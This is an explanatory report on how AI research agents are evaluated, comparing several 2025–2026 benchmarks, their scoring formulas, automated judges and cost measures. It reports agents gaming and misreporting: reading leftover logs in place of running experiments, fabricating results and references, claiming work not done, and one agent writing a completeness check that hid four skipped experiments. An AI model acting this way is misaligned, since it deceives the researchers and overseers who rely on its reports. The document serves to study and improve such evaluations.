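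Albert divides the work among several roles. After an initial exploration, a Theorist proposes competing hypotheses, a Director picks one to test and a Technician runs the experiment. They repeat these steps until the Director submits a theory or time runs out. Because each role leaves its own record, an evaluator can often tell whether a run failed because of poor ideas, a poor choice of experiment or poor execution.

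Language models from two companies then vote on how many rules the theory gets right, and people check many of the results. ARIA runs each model three times per world and keeps the best run. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other worlds.

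The score ignores wrong rules. An agent that submits five correct rules and ten false ones gets the same score as one that submits only the five correct ones, although its precision is 33% instead of 100%. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and plan to penalize false claims. Until then, extra guesses can raise an agent's score but never lower it, and keeping the best of three runs gives it three chances to guess well.

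An evaluator who knows the rules could still plot progress over time. The software could copy Albert's working theory every hour, without telling the agent, and count the correct and false rules in each copy. Both counts could fall as well as rise, so the evaluator should plot them for the current theory, not the best one so far. ARIA scores only the submitted theory and the time it took.

In Albert's early runs, some agents got around the test by searching old logs that were still visible for previous results, instead of running their own experiments. ARIA now isolates each run, for much the same reason that other benchmarks seal their verifiers.

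### Conditions written by an expert

Nobody has a reference answer for an open research question, but a scientist can often say in advance what a good answer would have to include. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories. For each of 15 papers, its author proposed an unpublished follow-up and listed the conditions it would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into a task description and a checklist, and the scientists made 112 corrections.

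The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions. It can use the internet and has no time limit. It must submit a new paper together with its code and logs. A submission has to pass three tests:

- Integrity: the paper contains no fabrication, and its claims match the code and logs.
- Completeness: the agent has handed in every required file and record.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

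Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers passed all three tests. Only one was complete, and 114 failed on integrity. The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68).

The table shows how many papers passed each test, first under the strict rule and then under a looser one that requires 90% of the conditions.

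| Agent | Integrity, all conditions | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (15 papers) | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (15) | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (15) | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Six other agents (90) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a system can meet most of the conditions and still score zero. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the scientists' conditions on average but didn't meet all of them for any of the 135 papers. If it had an independent 84% chance of meeting each condition, it would fully satisfy a paper with 20 conditions only 3% of the time. The real odds would be better because failures tend to cluster on the same papers, but a score of zero still doesn't mean that every paper was far from passing. The rule also treats a missing log as seriously as a wrong result, and 128 papers lacked a required file or record.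 However, 83 papers missed the scientific targets themselves.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times. To check it, Lee and colleagues had the original scientists read three anonymous submissions each and compared their comments with the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with all 41 comments about whether a paper had met its goal. The checklists covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses that the scientists raised, and the judge agreed on 83% of those covered. For comments on scientific quality and impact, the figures fell to 75% and 64%. Because the test starts from the scientists' comments, it doesn't measure how often the judge finds faults that a scientist would dismiss.

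GPT-6 Astra also came first among the agents. It may be the best of the nine, but a judge could favor work from its own model. Grading all the papers again with a different judge would help settle the question.

A judge can be consistent on individual conditions and still change its overall verdict. Lee and colleagues had two judges grade the same 52 papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer all four times on 95% of the scientists' conditions, compared with 90% for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude's overall grade stayed the same all four times for only 58% of the papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one changed answer can reverse a verdict, and Claude's changes were more often on the conditions that decided it.

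### Scoring the evidence behind a claim

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) has 40 tasks, drawn from 40 published studies in ten fields. The agent gets a neutral research goal and the data, but not the study's conclusions or methods, and decides for itself what to claim. A language model then scores each claim on 29 items in six groups, without an expert having to write conditions for each question. Each item gets full, half or no credit, and a test that the agent proposes but does not run gets none.

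| Group | Points available | Share earned by the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| A traceable chain from data to claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness to changes in data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Support from independent data | 10 | 0–0.4% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| A clear future test that could refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

The score for a task is

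score = 0.60 × S₁ + 0.20 × S₂ + bonuses − penalty

where S₁ and S₂ are the totals for the agent's two best distinct claims. One bonus gives up to 10 points for having several claims that score at least 40, and the other gives up to 10 for matching the original study's findings. The penalty takes off 5 points, up to a maximum of 10, for each claim that the agent's own results contradict.

Claude Code, OpenScience, Codex and DeepSeek Harness, all running on the same model, had average scores between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. No pairwise difference was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.118). The agents differed by as much as 25.5 points on single tasks, but each agent ran every task only once, so we can't tell how much of that difference was due to chance.

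The formula makes an average near 60 easy to reach with weak evidence, even though it can look like a passing grade. Claude Code's claims averaged about 36 points for their chain of evidence and 8 for novelty. Those 44 points are enough for a claim to count toward the first bonus without any controls or robustness checks. Bonuses, net of penalties, contributed about 16 of Claude Code's 60 points.

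The group scores are therefore more informative than the total. The agents documented their work well but rarely tested whether something else could explain the result, a weakness they also showed on the medical task in FIRE-Bench. The near-zero score for independent data is partly due to the benchmark's design, since some tasks supply only one dataset.

### Steps done and projects finished

Graders can also give partial credit for individual steps. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes two sets of 40 test tasks in which an agent takes a research idea through design, code, experiments and analysis to a written report. Language models grade the results against a checklist.

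Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that on the harder set, the best agent of August 2025 often completed 60 to 70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. The same level of skill can produce both figures. An agent with an independent 65% chance of getting each step right would complete an eight-step task perfectly about 3% of the time (0.65⁸ ≈ 0.03).

The step score is better for comparing agents, because nearly all of them have completion rates close to zero. Developers can also use it to see where agents fail. The completion rate matters more to someone who wants a usable result, since a project with one fabricated experiment may be worse than no project. A step score that weights every step equally does not reflect this.

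Step scores also depend on the judge. When one of its scoring models went out of service, Ai2 replaced it with a newer one that caught fabricated results and placeholder code more reliably. Ai2 then rescored the agents on its leaderboard because the old and new scores were not comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 leads the end-to-end category, but Ai2 cautions that a Claude model judges that category.

### Automated reviewers

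Some evaluators ask a language model to review the whole paper instead of using a checklist. The best case for this comes from *AI Scientist*, a system that writes machine-learning papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) tested the system's automated reviewer on past submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers, was 69%. The comparable figure for people was 66%, from an experiment in which two committees separately reviewed the same submissions to another conference.

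Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, got a less favorable result with a different reviewer. In their ResearchArena, three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. They first gave the papers to Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 on its ten-point scale, slightly above the 5.42 of a typical human submission to ICLR.

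Zhang and colleagues then tested the reviewer on 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR papers. The accepted papers scored 5.59 on average and the rejected ones 5.34. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would score higher than a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. They also read each review to decide whether it amounted to an acceptance, and found that the reviewer accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, for a balanced accuracy of 62%.

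The human reviewers' scores for the same two groups differed by 1.52. Comparing the software's gap with this one is unfair to the software, because the human scores helped decide which papers were accepted. The agreement between two independent committees is a better benchmark, and by that standard the software is only a little worse than people. But the software accepts half of the papers a conference rejects, so its reviews can't establish that agents write papers of conference quality.

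Three agents then reviewed the papers again with access to the code and logs. The average score fell by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex. The reviewers also changed, so access to the code and logs may not explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues' own inspection is stronger evidence.

| Agent | Paper doesn't match its code or results | Fabricated references | Too few experiments |
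|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

A reviewer given only the manuscript can't detect a mismatch between a paper and its logs. Claude Code's papers got the best scores from such a reviewer, but they failed a check against their logs about six times as often as Codex's papers did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

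Automated reviewers may also have biases that agents can exploit. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites audits in which language-model reviewers gave inflated scores to papers written by language models, rewarded confident overclaiming and marked down authors who disclosed risks. Some systems use such a reviewer to choose which papers to keep or to provide a reward in training, which favors work the reviewer overrates as well as good work.

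Automated judges seem to do better on narrower questions. Lee and colleagues' judge matched scientists in judging whether a paper met its stated goal, but did much worse in judging whether it was good science. An evaluator can use such a judge to reject papers whose numbers don't match their logs, then leave the rest to an expert.

### Does a good process trace predict a good result?

A process trace might help tell a sound method from a lucky guess. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) collects 558 such traces from seven models on tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. Each step has nine fields: the research phase, the model's stated reasoning, its action, the resulting observation, any error, the reason for any change of plan, the model's confidence, a step number and the time.

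Success rates alone can miss large differences between models. Three leading models had success rates between 84% and 89%, but Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08, about 30 times fewer. Two-thirds of Claude's errors were mistakes in using tools.

However, Bansal and Balaji couldn't predict from the traces which runs would succeed. They trained five kinds of model on eight summary features, such as the number of steps, errors and revisions. None was more accurate than always predicting success, which was right 69.3% of the time. That figure doesn't match the 87.3% success rate they report for the same 363 runs, so the test may have used a smaller set.

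The result is weak evidence against process traces in general. Half of the runs had at most two steps, which leaves little process to record. A language model judged success. An error count does not show whether the agent fixed the errors or whether they mattered, and an agent that attempts more difficult calculations will also get more error messages.

Lee and colleagues looked at longer runs and found that, among papers by the same agent, neither running time nor the number of steps was related to the share of conditions a paper met. Across agents, the slower ones did worse, probably because the slowest agents were also among the weakest.

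Reading the traces was more useful than counting their steps. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of them and found that in 58 the agent had accepted its own work too easily. In one run, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its launch program. It then wrote a completeness check based on the launcher's list instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent relied on that result in later reviews.

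That trace would look tidy to anyone who didn't compare it with the original plan. Good documentation is therefore not enough, as the TruthInsightBench agents also showed. The steps that matter most are those that could have changed the conclusion, such as a control, a repeat with different data or a comparison of the paper with its logs. In the medical task, skipping the race-free baseline led directly to a wrong answer.

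When there is no verifier, a sound process is also part of the result, because others have no reason to believe a theory that was guessed and never tested, even if it is correct. On a scored task, such as making a program faster, a correct guess still produces a fast program, and the score confirms it.

### Measuring efficiency without a curve

An evaluator can still measure efficiency by counting the claims that survive a check. If a claim or paper costs g to produce and v to check, and a share p of them passes, then

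cost per verified result = (g + v) / p

ResearchArena shows why the cost of checking matters. The agents' papers cost about $9 each on average. If that figure held for all three agents, and checking a paper against its code and logs took $100 of someone's time, checking a paper would cost about 11 times as much as producing it.

| Agent | Papers that pass | Cost per passing paper, writing only | With a $100 check |
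|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 95% | $9 | $115 |
| Claude Code | 69% | $13 | $158 |
| Kimi Code | 23% | $39 | $474 |

When an agent can write a paper for $9, nearly all the cost comes from checking it, so the most efficient agent is the one that wastes the least of the checker's time. A paper that passes the check matches its own records, but its claims may still be trivial or wrong.

If no result passes verification, the agent-hours per verified result are undefined. Lee and colleagues' agents worked for about 1,943 hours and produced no valid paper. If the 135 runs were independent, zero successes would be unlikely with a true success rate above about 2.2%, so a valid paper would probably take at least 650 agent-hours on average. That figure is uncertain because the runs share 15 topics and aren't fully independent.

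Counting claims also rewards agents for splitting one finding into several or choosing easy questions. A fixed list of target findings prevents both. In FIRE-Bench, Codex recovered 49.0% of the published claims for $2.21, and Claude Code recovered 48.3% for $12.67, so Claude Code cost nearly six times as much per recovered claim. But Codex made more false claims for every correct one, and someone would have to check those.

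ARIA instead divides its score by running time. Like points per hour, this can favor an agent that quickly submits a shallow theory. In ARIA's separate Alloy task, the agent mixes 40 compounds to make the best material it can, and loses points for each experiment after the first 15. When the agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Subtracting points for experiments works here because the material's quality can be measured, so the method doesn't carry over to judging a theory.

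For a theory, the closest equivalent is the number of experiments an agent needs to rule out the wrong explanations. Suppose 32 explanations are equally likely and each experiment gives a clear yes or no. An agent whose experiments each rule out half of the remaining explanations finds the right one in five experiments. An agent that tests the explanations one at a time needs about 16 on average. Both agents reach the same theory and differ only in how well they designed their experiments.

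ARIA's worlds are a good place to test how well an agent rejects false explanations, because the evaluator knows which explanations are false and Albert's logs show when the Theorist proposes a hypothesis and when the agent drops it. The evaluator would also have to record the true explanations that the agent drops by mistake, because otherwise an agent could do well by rejecting everything.

In real research, nobody has a complete list of wrong explanations, but an expert can name a few likely ones before the run, such as the leftover hints in the medical notes. The evaluator can then count how many experiments the agent runs before it tests each one. The agents in TruthInsightBench earned so few points for controls that many would probably never test any of these explanations. The evaluator should therefore publish the count together with the share of explanations that were never tested,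 as with runs that never reach a threshold.
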